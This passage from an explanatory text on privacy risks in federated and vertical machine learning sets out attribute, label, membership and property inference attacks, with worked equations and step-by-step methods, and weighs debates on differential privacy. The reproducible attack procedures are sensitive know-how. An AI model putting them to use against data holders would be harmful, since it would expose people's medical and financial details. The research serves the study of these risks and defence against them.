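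Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, explain why confidence alone can be a poor guide. In a logistic regression where being male always raises the predicted chance of a high income, "male" fits every high earner better and "female" fits every low earner better, whatever else is in their records. An attacker using only confidence therefore guesses that all high earners are men and all low earners are women. Diana and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks trained on income data.

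A participant can supply the missing prior by training a small model on its own patients' records to predict diabetes from the other attributes. It can also test the attack on records it submitted itself, by hiding a value and counting how often it guesses that value correctly.

### When the outcome is a number

A model that predicts a number gives the attacker more information than one that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, because its predictions can be too high or too low. In Diana and colleagues' study of federated learning with such models, the attacker guesses the value that gives the smallest prediction error.

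For a linear regression, they prove a lower limit on the accuracy of this attack when the unknown attribute is a yes-or-no one:

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the targeted party's records and θ is the attribute's coefficient. The reason is simple. The two candidate predictions are θ apart, so the attacker can guess wrong only if the model's error for that person is at least θ/2. The mean squared error limits how many people can have errors that large.

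Suppose smoking adds $24,000 to someone's predicted medical bill, and the root mean squared error is $6,000. The attacker can guess wrong only where the error is at least $12,000, which can happen in at most a quarter of the records, so at least 75% of the guesses are correct. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, about 98% are correct. If smoking added only $6,000, the formula would not guarantee any correct guesses.

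Diana and colleagues ran their experiments on small neural networks and three datasets. The attacker knew everything in the targeted party's records except the attribute it was trying to guess.

| Data | Parties | Outcome | Unknown attribute | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,339 medical insurance records | 2 | Medical charges | Smoker or not | 95.9% |
| 15,982 census records from Louisiana | 10 | Income | Gender | 75.3% |
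| 332,900 census records from the US and Puerto Rico | 51 | Income | Gender | 55.8% |

The figure for smoking is less impressive than it looks because most people do not smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would also do well. In the Louisiana data, the attack worked better the more the parties' data differed. But the way Diana and colleagues divided the records also made gender and income more closely related within each party, which helps any attack of this kind.

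The attacker in these results used the last model the targeted party sent to the server, not the finished joint model. That model fits the party's own records more closely, so the errors are smaller and the guesses are better. With only two parties, A can work out B's model from the average. With more parties, A would normally have to use the joint model, unless it can intercept another party's messages.

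### What the parameters add

A participant that holds the parameters can examine the model's internal computations as well as its predictions. Jayaraman and Evans developed an attack that uses the activations of individual neurons, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes when making a prediction from a record.

The attacker looks for patients with one particular value, such as Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas hospital data. It needs some similar records with known ethnicity, which a participant has. It sets the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, runs them through the network, and picks the ten neurons whose activations are most positively correlated with the patient actually being Hispanic. Since every record now has the same entry for ethnicity, these neurons must be responding to how that entry fits with the rest of the record. The attacker then enters "Hispanic"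 in each target record and uses a weighted average of the ten activations as the score.

With 500 known records, the attacker ranked 10,000 patients from the training data by how likely they were to be Hispanic and picked the top 100. About 28% of all the patients were Hispanic. When the attacker ranked by the model's confidence alone, 28% of the picks were Hispanic, no better than picking at random. The share rose to 52% with ranking by neurons, and to 62% when the attacker multiplied that score by the prior. In the census data, where 6% of people were Asian, 5% of the picks were Asian with the confidence ranking and 82% with the neuron ranking.

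So a model can seem harmless when people can only query it, but still reveal a good deal to someone who can see its parameters. Seeing the parameters helps most when the attacker has few similar records. With 5,000 such records, an attacker did about as well using imputation, which fills in the value from general patterns without the joint model.

### Solving for a partner's columns

In vertical federated learning, the values A doesn't know are in B's columns. When the parties make a joint prediction for someone, a secure protocol can ensure that A sees only the result.

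That result can be enough. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, use the example of a bank that wants to assess credit card applicants. The bank knows their age and income, and a financial technology company knows their deposits and how often they shop online. If the joint model is a logistic regression, a prediction p satisfies

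ln(p/(1 − p)) = intercept + the bank's contribution + the company's contribution

where each contribution is the sum of the party's values multiplied by their weights. The bank knows everything in this equation except the company's values.

Suppose the company supplies a single column with a weight of 0.5. For one applicant, the prediction is 0.8, the intercept is −1 and the bank's contribution is 0.9. The log-odds of the prediction are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The company's contribution is therefore 1.386 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.486, and the hidden value is 1.486/0.5, or about 2.97. The bank can calculate this without guessing or knowing anything about the company's customers in general.

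The equation holds for anyone the parties score together, including people who were not in the training data, so the attack does not depend on overfitting.

A model with more classes gives more equations. With c classes, there are c − 1 independent differences between the logarithms of the confidence scores, and each difference gives an equation with no new unknowns. The bank can therefore solve for up to c − 1 hidden values exactly, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others.

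In Luo and colleagues' example there are three classes and two hidden columns. For a 25-year-old with an income of 2,000, the confidence scores are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After subtracting its own contributions, the bank has

0.0003 × deposit + 0.01 × purchases = 2.434

−0.0002 × deposit + 0.03 × purchases = −1.511

and finds a deposit of 8,011.8 and 3.046 purchases. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small differences come from rounding the scores.

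Luo and colleagues confirmed this on real data. In one dataset with 48 columns and 11 classes, the attacker recovered ten hidden columns without error. With a yes-or-no model, the attacker could recover only one. But if the parties train several models on the same columns, for example to predict readmission, infection and death, each model gives the attacker another equation about the same patient.

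When A can calculate an unknown value exactly, the inference is close to reconstruction. By repeating the calculation for every patient the parties score, A can copy B's columns in full without starting with any of their values. This differs from reconstruction because A already held the other columns and knew whose records they were.

### More unknowns than equations

If B contributes more columns than there are equations, infinitely many combinations of values fit the prediction. Luo and colleagues' attacker picks the combination with the smallest sum of squared values. This is a fair estimate only if the true values are small. Even so, it was much better than random guessing on several of their datasets.

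When the hidden columns contain only yes or no, a participant can work out more values than it has equations. Suppose B supplies three such columns with weights of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.3, and A calculates that B's contribution is 2.8. Of the eight possible combinations, only "yes, no, yes" adds up to 2.8, so A learns all three values from a single prediction. With many columns or imprecise predictions, combinations become hard to tell apart.

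A decision tree reveals ranges instead of exact values because it sorts people by a series of thresholds, some on A's columns and some on B's. In Luo and colleagues' example, a tree has five paths. The applicant's age and income rule out three of them, and only one of the remaining two ends in the class that the model predicted. That path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank now knows that the applicant has one.

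For neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees), Luo and colleagues use many predictions at once. The attacker trains a second network that takes the attacker's own columns and some random numbers and outputs guesses for the hidden columns. The attacker runs the joint model on each completed record, compares the result with the real prediction, and adjusts the second network to reduce the difference. The more predictions the attacker has collected, the better the second network learns how the hidden columns relate to the known ones. The guesses are most accurate for values closely related to what the attacker knows. For example, a bank that knows someone's income can expect a better estimate of their deposit than of their shopping habits.

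Luo and colleagues tested this attack on a logistic regression for a bank's marketing data, with every column scaled to run from 0 to 1 and 40% of the columns hidden. The attack's mean squared error was 0.12, against 0.25 for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because much of its error comes from its own randomness. Guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.16 to 0.18. The attack was still better than that, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

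All of these attacks assume that A sees the confidence scores and can run the complete model, including the part that reads B's columns. Solving the equations also requires knowing B's weights. Luo and colleagues argue that the party making the decisions needs this access to check and explain them. In many vertical systems, however, each party keeps its part of the model private. A can still calculate B's total contribution for each patient if the model is a logistic regression and A knows the intercept. If B has only one column, A can use these totals to rank the patients by the hidden value, but without knowing whether the order is ascending or descending. If A also knows one patient's true value, and it isn't zero, A can calculate the weight and then every other patient's value.

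Rounding the prediction can also make A's guess less accurate. If A sees the prediction of 0.8 only to one decimal place, the true figure may be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, and the hidden value in the earlier example may be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.7. In Luo and colleagues' tests, rounding to one decimal place made the equation-solving attack worse than random guessing, but rounding to three made little difference. Rounding barely affected the attack with the second network.

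### Inferring the outcome

The party without the outcomes can also try to guess the other party's data. Suppose A knows which patients had a certain disease, and B supplies only scans. B never receives the disease outcomes or the final predictions.

In one common design, the parties split a neural network in two. B's part, the bottom model, turns each scan into a list of numbers, which B sends to A. A's part, the top model, combines B's numbers with A's own to make the prediction. During training, A sends back corrections that B uses to adjust its numbers and improve the prediction. B's bottom model gradually learns to pick out whatever in the scans helps predict the disease.

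Fu, Zhang and colleagues show in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* that B can use this to infer the outcomes. After the joint training, B adds a new final layer to its bottom model and trains the combined model on a few dozen patients whose outcomes it knows and many whose outcomes it doesn't. The resulting model predicts outcomes from B's columns alone, so B can apply it to patients in the training data and to anyone else whose scans it has.

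Tests of the attack used six datasets, three of which are in the table. B held about half of the data on each example. For the tissue images, the score is F1, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive guesses that are correct.

| Data | Known outcomes | Score on training data | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 80% | 63% |
| Images of breast tissue | 70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
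| Clicks on advertisements | 100 | 68% | 68% |

Starting from the trained bottom model made the attack much more accurate. When the attacker used the same 40 labelled photographs with an untrained bottom model, accuracy on the training data was 17%. With ten labelled photographs, one for each class, it was 66% with the trained bottom model and 12% with an untrained one. The gap in accuracy between training data and new data in the first row suggests that the bottom model had retained information about individual photographs. The tissue images and the advertisements show almost no such gap.

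How much B can infer also depends on its share of the columns. In the advertising data, the attack hardly worked when B held one eighth of them, but its guesses were right more than 65% of the time when B held over 35%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that such results are largely an illusion. They find that the bottom model mainly learns the structure of its own columns, while the top model learns how that structure relates to the outcome. The attack would then succeed only where the structure happens to match the outcome, as when ten kinds of handwritten digit match ten labels. To test this, they kept the images but changed the task to classifying digits as odd or even. The score of an attack like Fu and colleagues' fell from 94% to 19%.

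The scoring causes most of that fall. Liu and colleagues divide the attack's accuracy by 50%, the accuracy of random guessing on the new task, and multiply the result by 10%, the accuracy of random guessing on the old one. Even a perfect attack on the new task would therefore score only 20%. A score of 19% means the attacker inferred about 93% of the outcomes correctly, almost as many as before.

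Other results support their argument better. On photographs of house numbers, a simpler attack that sorts the bottom model's outputs into groups scored twice as well as random guessing on the original task and no better than random guessing on the most altered one. When they kept the task the same but moved three layers from the bottom model to the top model, the accuracy of the attack with a new final layer fell from 84% to 65% on the house numbers and from 43% to 29% on CIFAR-10. So the attack works, but how well depends on the task and on how much of the network the curious party holds.

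Some vertical systems have no top model and just add up the parties' outputs, so the corrections reveal the outcome. For each class, B receives the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Suppose the model gave a patient a 30% chance of having the disease, and the patient does have it. B receives −0.7 for "disease" and +0.7 for "no disease". Only the true class can have a negative number, so B can tell the outcome from the signs. Fu and colleagues used this method to infer every outcome in the training data correctly in all six datasets. This method does not work for new patients, because A sends corrections only during training. But B can use the inferred outcomes as labelled examples for the attack with a new final layer.

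Joint decision trees have a similar weakness. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack in which a party looks at which people the tree groups together. People in the same group tend to have the same outcome, so a party that knows one person's outcome can infer the others'.

### What matching the records reveals

Before vertical training, the parties can match their records using private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that compares two lists and reveals only the names on both. Every party still learns who is in the training data, so membership inference is not a separate attack, as Luo and colleagues note.

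This can be worse for the people concerned than an attack. Suppose A is a general hospital with 50,000 patients and B is an addiction clinic with 2,000, and 300 people are on both lists. A learns which 300 of its patients went to the clinic, and that the other 49,700 are not on the clinic's list. The membership tests on a finished model give only probabilities, but here A gets a definite answer for each of its patients, apart from errors such as misspelled names. A does not learn who the clinic's other 1,700 patients are.

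A dishonest participant could find out about some of them too. It could add people it has never treated, such as job applicants or neighbours, to its list and see which of them match. Private set intersection hides the names that do not match, but it does not check that the people on A's list are A's patients.

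## When is a correct guess a leak and when is it general knowledge?

Hospitals A, B and C have trained a joint model that predicts chronic lung disease. A knows that a certain smoker is a patient of B, but not whether he has the disease. It enters his age, his smoking history and whatever else it knows, and the model gives a risk of 30%. How much this leaks about him depends on what A would have estimated otherwise. Suppose the estimates are these:

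| What A can use | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Only its own records | 8% |
| A model trained by A and C | 10% |
| A model trained by A, B and C without his record | 24% |
| The actual joint model | 30% |

The patient's own record accounts for 6 percentage points. B's participation accounts for 20, and the joint training as a whole for 22.

He could have prevented the 6 points by keeping his record out of the training. The 20 points come from everything B contributed, which B may regard as a trade secret. The 22 points affect every smoker like him, including those who have never been to any of the three hospitals.

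Whether a guess counts as a leak therefore depends on what it is compared with. If a model trained without his record also gave 30%, his record would have leaked nothing, but A would know just as much about him. If A could already estimate 30% from its own patients' data, A would have learned nothing from the joint model.

With only two hospitals, a model trained without B is one that A trains alone, so the first two rows are the same. A can calculate that row by itself. All the hospitals would have to train again to fill in the row without his record.

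### Without this record

The definition of differential privacy rests on this comparison. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give it as follows. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr(output from D is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(output from D′ is in S)

If epsilon is 0.1, adding the smoker's record can make any given output at most about 10.5% more likely. A is comparing two possible versions of his record, one with the disease and one without. Each version can change the likelihood of the released model by a factor of up to exp(ε), and one can raise it while the other lowers it, so A's odds that he has the disease can change by a factor of at most exp(2ε). If A would estimate a 24% chance of disease from a model that it knew excluded his record, including the record can raise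 that estimate to at most 28%. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is 70%.

For models without such a guarantee, researchers usually compare how often an attack succeeds on members and on similar non-members. In the warfarin study, the difference was 3 percentage points. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a model revealed the values of one member in a hundred and nothing about the rest, the difference would be at most one point.

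*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) describes another test, which trains a second model with the same settings on entirely different records. If the original model consistently guesses its own training records better than the second model does, it has probably memorized some of them. This test replaces all the records at once, so it works only if the two datasets are similar. If the second model's data came from another hospital, it might make worse guesses simply because that hospital treats different patients.

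Among 10,000 training patients from Texas hospitals, Jayaraman and Evans found an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom their attack on the model's neurons identified with high confidence, but who were probably not Hispanic according to imputation. When they removed these patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and 11 others had become exposed.

The conclusion that the attack uses general patterns rather than individual records is plausible, but the test leaves some doubt. The 11 new cases suggest that the list changes whenever the model is retrained. Finding out whether removal protected any of the other 16 patients would also require retraining with everyone included.

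Jayaraman and Evans also trained a model with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 1. The neuron attack was right for 49% of its 100 most confident picks among training patients and 48% among other patients. Differential privacy guarantees that these two figures will be close. But the attack had also been right for 49% on the ordinary model, so differential privacy did not make the attack less accurate. It did reduce the model's accuracy at predicting surgical procedures for new patients, from 46% to 30%.

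Some attribute inferences do depend on the person's own record. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) tests an attack on synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble real ones. The test separates inferences that depend on a person's participation from those an attacker could make from the population. For some people, the attacker could learn the hidden values only because they were in the data.

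In vertical federated learning, comparing models trained with and without a customer's data can miss a leak entirely. The bank that solved an equation for a customer's deposit would have found it just as exactly with a model trained without that customer, because the partner supplies the value again whenever the parties make a prediction. The leak shows up when we compare what the bank learned with what it would have learned if the partner had not supplied the value for that prediction.

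A correct guess about membership can come from general knowledge too. If B is the only hospital on an island, A can guess without looking at the model that an islander was in B's data. The model leaks membership only to the extent that it makes A more certain.

### Without this party

B also has secrets about its patients as a group, such as the share who are women or who have a certain insurer. Removing one of B's 2,000 patients changes such a share by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A comparison that leaves out one record therefore misses even a large leak that leaving out all of B's data can reveal.

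Zhang and colleagues tested whether one of two parties could infer such a share from the joint model. For the hospital example, the attack works like this:

1. A takes 10,000 similar records and draws many possible versions of B's data from them. In half of the versions, women make up a third of the patients, and in the other half, two thirds.
2. It adds its own records to each version and trains a shadow model on the result, 100 in all.
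3. It runs the same patients, up to 1,000 of them, through every shadow model and joins each model's predictions into one long list.
4. It trains a classifier to tell from such a list which share of women B's data had.
5. It runs the same patients through the joint model and gives the resulting list to the classifier.

An attacker can infer B's mix of patients from hundreds of predictions together, though a single prediction contains almost no information about it. In the hospital and census tests, each party supplied 2,000 records. The attribute was split one third to two thirds in the attacker's own data, so the classifier had to distinguish a joint dataset with that split from one split about equally.

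The table shows how often the attacker was right. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Joint model's task | Attribute whose share the attacker infers | Attribute used in training | Attribute left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | Hospital stay or not | Sex | 73% | 69% |
| Hospital patients | Hospital stay or not | Number of medical claims | 65% | 63% |
| US census | Level of education | Income | 98% | 96% |
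| US communities | Crime rate | Income | 78% | 60% |
| US communities | Crime rate | Divorce rate | 61% | 59% |
| Reviews of doctors | Good or bad review | Doctor's specialty | – | 70% |
| Amazon products | Good or bad review | Type of product | 86% | 72% |

Leaving the attribute out of the training data often made little difference to the attack, because other columns are related to it. A model trained without patients' sex still depends on how many pregnancies and prostate operations are in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues added an artificial attribute unrelated to the others, the attack did no better than chance.

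The attack can also estimate the share more finely. When the attacker had to pick the share for sex in the census data from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, it was right 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

In the tests with an artificial attribute, an attack on a neural network's parameters did much worse than one on its predictions, whereas having the parameters helped in the neuron attack. One reason is that the neurons can be in any order without changing what the network computes, so a simple classifier has trouble comparing two networks.

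These results show that B's data affect the model in a way A can detect, but a 50% baseline is only appropriate if A has no prior knowledge, and A usually has some. For example, anyone could guess without seeing the model that a hospital with a large maternity ward has more female than male patients. The attack matters most for facts that A could not look up or guess, such as which products sell best at a rival shop.

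B also benefits from joint training, which improved the other party's model by 0.5% to 4.5% in these experiments. B has to decide whether that improvement is worth the risk of revealing its mix of patients or products.

If more than two parties take part, the attacker may learn that the joint data contain many women without being able to tell whose patients they are. But a party that joins later is less protected. If B joins later, A can compare the models from before and after, which is nearly the same as comparing models trained without and with B's data.

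Zhang and colleagues tested this on census data with an attacker, an earlier partner and a newcomer. The attacker used the models trained before and after the newcomer joined to guess which sex was more common in the newcomer's data. Neither model used sex as an input. The guess was right 85% to 87% of the time when the newcomer's data had the same majority as the earlier partner's, and 63% to 72% of the time when it didn't.

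They conclude that the last party to join is the most exposed. This makes sense, since the two models differ mainly because of the newcomer's data. But the experiment measured only the newcomer's exposure, so it does not show how much more exposed the newcomer was than the earlier partner.

### Without any joint model

A participant could impute missing values from its own records even if it had never joined. The joint model adds only the information that the participant could not have learned from those records.

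Jayaraman and Evans measured this difference by searching for Hispanic patients. The training data came from 441 Texas hospitals, and the attackers had other records from the same hospitals that included ethnicity. The table shows the share of an attacker's top 100 picks that were correct. Picking at random would be correct 28% of the time.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | Imputation and queries | Imputation and parameters |
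|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

For imputation, the attacker trained a neural network on its own records to predict ethnicity from the other attributes. For the last two columns, a decision tree combined this prediction with either the joint model's confidence or its neuron activations.

With 5,000 records, the joint model added nothing beyond chance variation. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking at random, but access to the model's parameters raised the share of correct guesses to 50%. Access to queries alone helped much less, and the gains were mostly within the margin of error.

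In the census data, the attackers were looking for the 6% of people who were Asian. When they used imputation alone, 91% of their picks were correct with 5,000 records, 25% with 500 and 55% with 50. When they also used the model's parameters, the figures were 87%, 85% and 73%.

Imputation was less than half as successful with 500 records as with 50, even though an attacker with 500 could have discarded 450 of them. This suggests that the imputation was poorly trained, so the gap of 60 percentage points at 500 records probably overstates what the joint model added. A stronger imputation method would be a fairer baseline.

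Imputation depends on how representative the attacker's records are, as well as how many there are. When the Texas attacker's 5,000 records came only from the 266 smallest hospitals, where fewer patients were Hispanic, the share of correct guesses from imputation fell from 62% to 44%. Ranking by neurons and multiplying the score by the imputed probability raised it to 52%. When the records came from the seven largest hospitals, imputation was right for 63%, so the parameters added nothing.

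The same joint model can thus leak a lot to one participant and nothing to another. A large city hospital may already be able to guess everything the model would help it guess, while a small rural hospital with few Hispanic patients could learn a good deal about the patients of its partners in the city. The difference depends on how many relevant patients a participant has, which can be very few in a small dataset. For example, an attacker with 50 records from the census data would expect only three of them to describe Asian people.

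Jayaraman and Evans' attackers, however, were not participants, and the training data did not include the attackers' own records. A participant's records are in the training data, so the joint model partly reflects what the participant already knew. This matters little for a hospital that supplied 1% of the data and a lot for one that supplied half. A participant should therefore compare the joint model with the best imputation it can do from all its own records, including those it did not submit.

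*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) refines the comparison by distinguishing practical imputation, which uses whatever data the attacker could realistically get, from ideal imputation. It examines occupational groups separately because a hidden attribute may be much easier to guess in some groups than in others. Two attacks that only query the model did better than practical imputation in three of the five most vulnerable groups, but ideal imputation did about as well as the attacks in two of those three.

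So queries can help more than the Texas results suggest, at least for some groups. In the two groups where ideal imputation did equally well, the model seems to have made up for the attacker's poor data. This doesn't require a leak from individual records, but the attacker still guessed better than it could have without the model.

Researchers now also apply such baselines to synthetic data. The attack in *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) guesses a missing value from the most similar synthetic records, then makes the same guess from the most similar records in a separate real dataset. The first guess counts as a leak only if it is closer to the true value than the second.

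The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether data leaked. For example, the US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct people's records from its own published tables and then identify the people. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), critics compared the results with assigning everyone the majority race or ethnicity, and the attack showed no vulnerability by that baseline.

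That does not settle whether the tables were safe, because guessing the majority value is always wrong for minorities, who may have the most to lose from a correct guess. Jayaraman and Evans make a similar point when they score only an attacker's most confident guesses about a minority group.

### The smoker who did not join the study

Suppose the smoker has never been a patient at any of the three hospitals. A's estimate of his risk still rises from 8% to 24%, because the joint model contains a pattern that holds for smokers like him. Researchers disagree about whether this violates his privacy.

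Under a standard Dalenius proposed in 1977, a correct guess about a person is a leak if the attacker could not have made it without access to the statistical database. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can prevent all such leaks, because an attacker may have outside information that reveals something about a person only when combined with the release.

Suppose the hospitals are about to publish their patients' average length of stay, rounded to the nearest hour. Someone who has seen the data tells A: "Your neighbour has HIV if the number is even, and does not if it is odd." This hint is useless by itself, because nobody can predict whether the number will be odd or even. Once the hospitals publish the average, A knows the neighbour's HIV status, although the average alone reveals nothing about HIV.

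The general proof does the same with longer secrets. From the parts of the release that nobody could predict, it derives a string of random-looking bits, r, which is as long as the secret, y. The hint contains y combined with r bit by bit, so that anyone who knows r can undo the combination. An attacker can calculate r from the release, but without the release the hint looks random. An attacker with both the release and the hint succeeds more often than one with only the hint, by at least

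1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2^−ℓ)

where γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of the chosen kind, μ is an upper limit on an attacker's chance of finding one from the release without a hint, δ is a small error in making the bits random, and ℓ is the secret's length in bits. If γ is 1%, μ is 5%, δ is 1% and the secret has 20 bits, the difference is about 93 percentage points. Adding noise to the release does not prevent this, since the hint can include information that corrects the errors.

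Dwork and Naor concede that such an attacker is "arguably contrived", but they argue that the problem arises because the release is useful. If people can learn something new from it, somebody may have outside information that turns what they learn into a fact about a particular person.

Their more natural example is the broadcaster Terry Gross. If A knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, it can work out her height from a table of average heights, even if she is not in the data. Dwork and Naor therefore settle for differential privacy. If an insurer consults a differentially private database before deciding whether to insure her, her chance of getting cover will be about the same whether or not the database includes her record. The insurer may still turn her down because of what it learned from other people's records.

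Bun, Desfontaines and eight other specialists in privacy and cryptography defend this approach in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), using the example of a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies showed before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is raised. They argue that calling this inference a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

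They were responding to a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to protect its figures with differential privacy, and researchers had tested how well someone could predict people's race or ethnicity by combining such figures with their names and addresses. For about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, the predictions appeared to be as accurate as those based on the 2010 census. The researchers took this as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

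Bun and colleagues see the same result as a sign that the method works, because it preserved the general pattern and protected the individual answers. They note that the prediction changes if a person moves across the country or takes another name. The prediction therefore reflects how names and places relate to ethnicity, and reveals nothing specific to that person's census form.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise objects to defining a privacy violation by comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, because anything learned from the release then counts as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference is just "science".

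Cormode (2010) takes the opposite view in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*. He used counts protected by differential privacy to build a simple classifier that guesses a hidden attribute from a person's other details. The noise added to the counts hides individuals but hardly affects the overall pattern. For example, if 900 of 3,000 smokers have a disease, changing each count by 20 is enough to hide any one smoker, but the share with the disease stays between about 29% and 31%.

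Cormode tested the classifier on a census survey of about 30,700 people and a survey of about 10,100 internet users. It guessed occupation and marital status about as well for people whose records he had withheld as for those in the data. In some tests, 85% of its most confident guesses were correct. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common value, even with an epsilon of 0.01, which adds a great deal of noise.

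Cormode argues that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who is confident that they know someone's private information does not care whether that person took part in the study. His example is a genetic study that took years and cost millions. No attacker would repeat such a study to learn about one person, but anyone can use the published results for free.

Jayaraman and Evans also hold that such inferences can be harmful, since a person who suffers from a correct guess does not care whether it came from their own record or from other people's. But in their view, releasing the model adds no risk if the pattern is already public and attackers could make the same guesses by imputation. They see reason for alarm when the pattern is not public and the model improves attackers' guesses.

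The two sides largely agree that withholding one record does little to prevent guesses based on general patterns, and that differential privacy does not prevent them either. They disagree about whether "privacy" should cover such guesses, and their examples support different answers. People have long known that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer needs no new model to charge Mr. S more. But the genetic study gives an attacker information it could not have found on its own.

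Joint training usually resembles the genetic study. The hospitals train together to find patterns that none of them can find alone, and those patterns help both with treating people and with guessing facts about them. For the smoker, an estimate of 24% instead of 8% could lead a doctor to offer an early scan and an insurer to refuse him a policy. He has no record to withdraw, so only the hospitals can decide who can use the model.

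## How much more can a participant learn by watching the training or choosing its own records?

In most of the attacks above, hospital A submits its true records and then studies the finished joint model. In federated learning, A also receives the current model in every round of training. In any kind of joint training, A chooses which records to submit. Both the intermediate models and the choice of records can help A learn more about hospital B's patients.

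### Following the model from round to round

Suppose A and B have the same number of patients, and the server averages their models. If A sent 0.50 for one parameter and the server returns an average of 0.52, B must have sent 0.54. A can repeat this for every parameter in every round. With more partners, A can work out only the average of the others' models.

An update reveals more when it depends on fewer records. If the hospitals send an update after every small batch, B's update may come from a few dozen patients, and each patient affects that update much more than they affect the finished model. Melis and colleagues used this to attack models that take text or lists of places as input. Such a model has a separate row of parameters for each word or place, and a batch changes only the rows for the words or places in it. The attacker subtracts its own update, checks which rows still changed,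 and flags a record as a member if a single batch changed the rows for everything in that record.

One test of this attack used a model that predicts people's gender from the places they visited in New York. The data covered about 15,500 users of the Foursquare app, and each of two parties held half. The attack never missed a member, because a member's places always appear together in at least one batch. With batches of 100 people, 99% of the flagged records were members. With batches of 2,000, only 62% were, because a large batch contains so many places that non-members often match by chance. If half of the tested people were members, the attack also flagged about 61% of the non-members at that batch size.

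The same updates can reveal when something enters the data. In another test, two parties trained a model to recognize gender from photographs, and the attacker had other pictures of certain people. It could tell when its partner was training on photographs of each person. Similarly, a hospital that keeps updating a joint model with new patients could reveal when a rare disease appears among them. The attack became unreliable when the parties trained on all their data before sending a model. With three or five parties, Melis and colleagues detected two people but failed to detect two others, although each person's pictures made up 80% of one party's data.

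*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) presents an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data, without requiring small batches or separate rows for words. The attacker calculates how each parameter would have to change to reduce the model's error on that record. Training has already made most of these changes for the records it used, so the remaining changes tend to be smaller for those records than for others. The attacker combines the calculations from several intermediate models in a classifier, which it trains on records whose membership it knows.

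The test used four parties and five intermediate models. Half of the tested records in the table are members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and DenseNet and AlexNet are neural network designs. The first column of results is for an attacker that has only the final parameters of a model trained by a single owner.

| Data | Final parameters, single owner | Participant that watches | Participant that interferes | Server that watches | Server that interferes |
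|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 74.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 75.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| Texas hospital records | 68.3% | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 73.4% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |

A participant can interfere by altering its own updates so that the joint model does worse on a particular record. If another party has that record, its training quickly corrects the error, and the interfering participant can see the correction. This added 3 to 5 percentage points. A server can also cut one party off from the others' updates, so that the party's model depends more on its own records.

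The participant that watched the training did slightly worse than an attacker with only the final parameters of an ordinary model. But the two attacked different models, and averaging four parties' updates weakens each record's effect, so seeing intermediate models may still help. On AlexNet, the participant's accuracy fell from 89% with two parties to 67% with five. Nasr and colleagues did not test the same participant with only the final joint model, so their results cannot show how much the earlier models added.

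Their attacker also had a lot of help, since on CIFAR-100 it knew 15,000 members and 5,000 non-members from which to learn the difference. They reported overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many members the attack would find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Later rounds reveal the most. In the AlexNet test, the server was right 57% of the time using models from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85% of the time using models from passes 100 to 300. The model seems to learn general patterns first and the peculiarities of single records later. Bai and colleagues also found that, in training that ran for 100 rounds, the gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after round 60.

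The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes attacks on single updates from attacks that follow a trend over many rounds. Bai and colleagues tested seven trend-based attacks on CIFAR-100 with ten parties. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks identified between 2% and 12% of the records used in training. When the parties' data differed strongly, one attack identified 76%.

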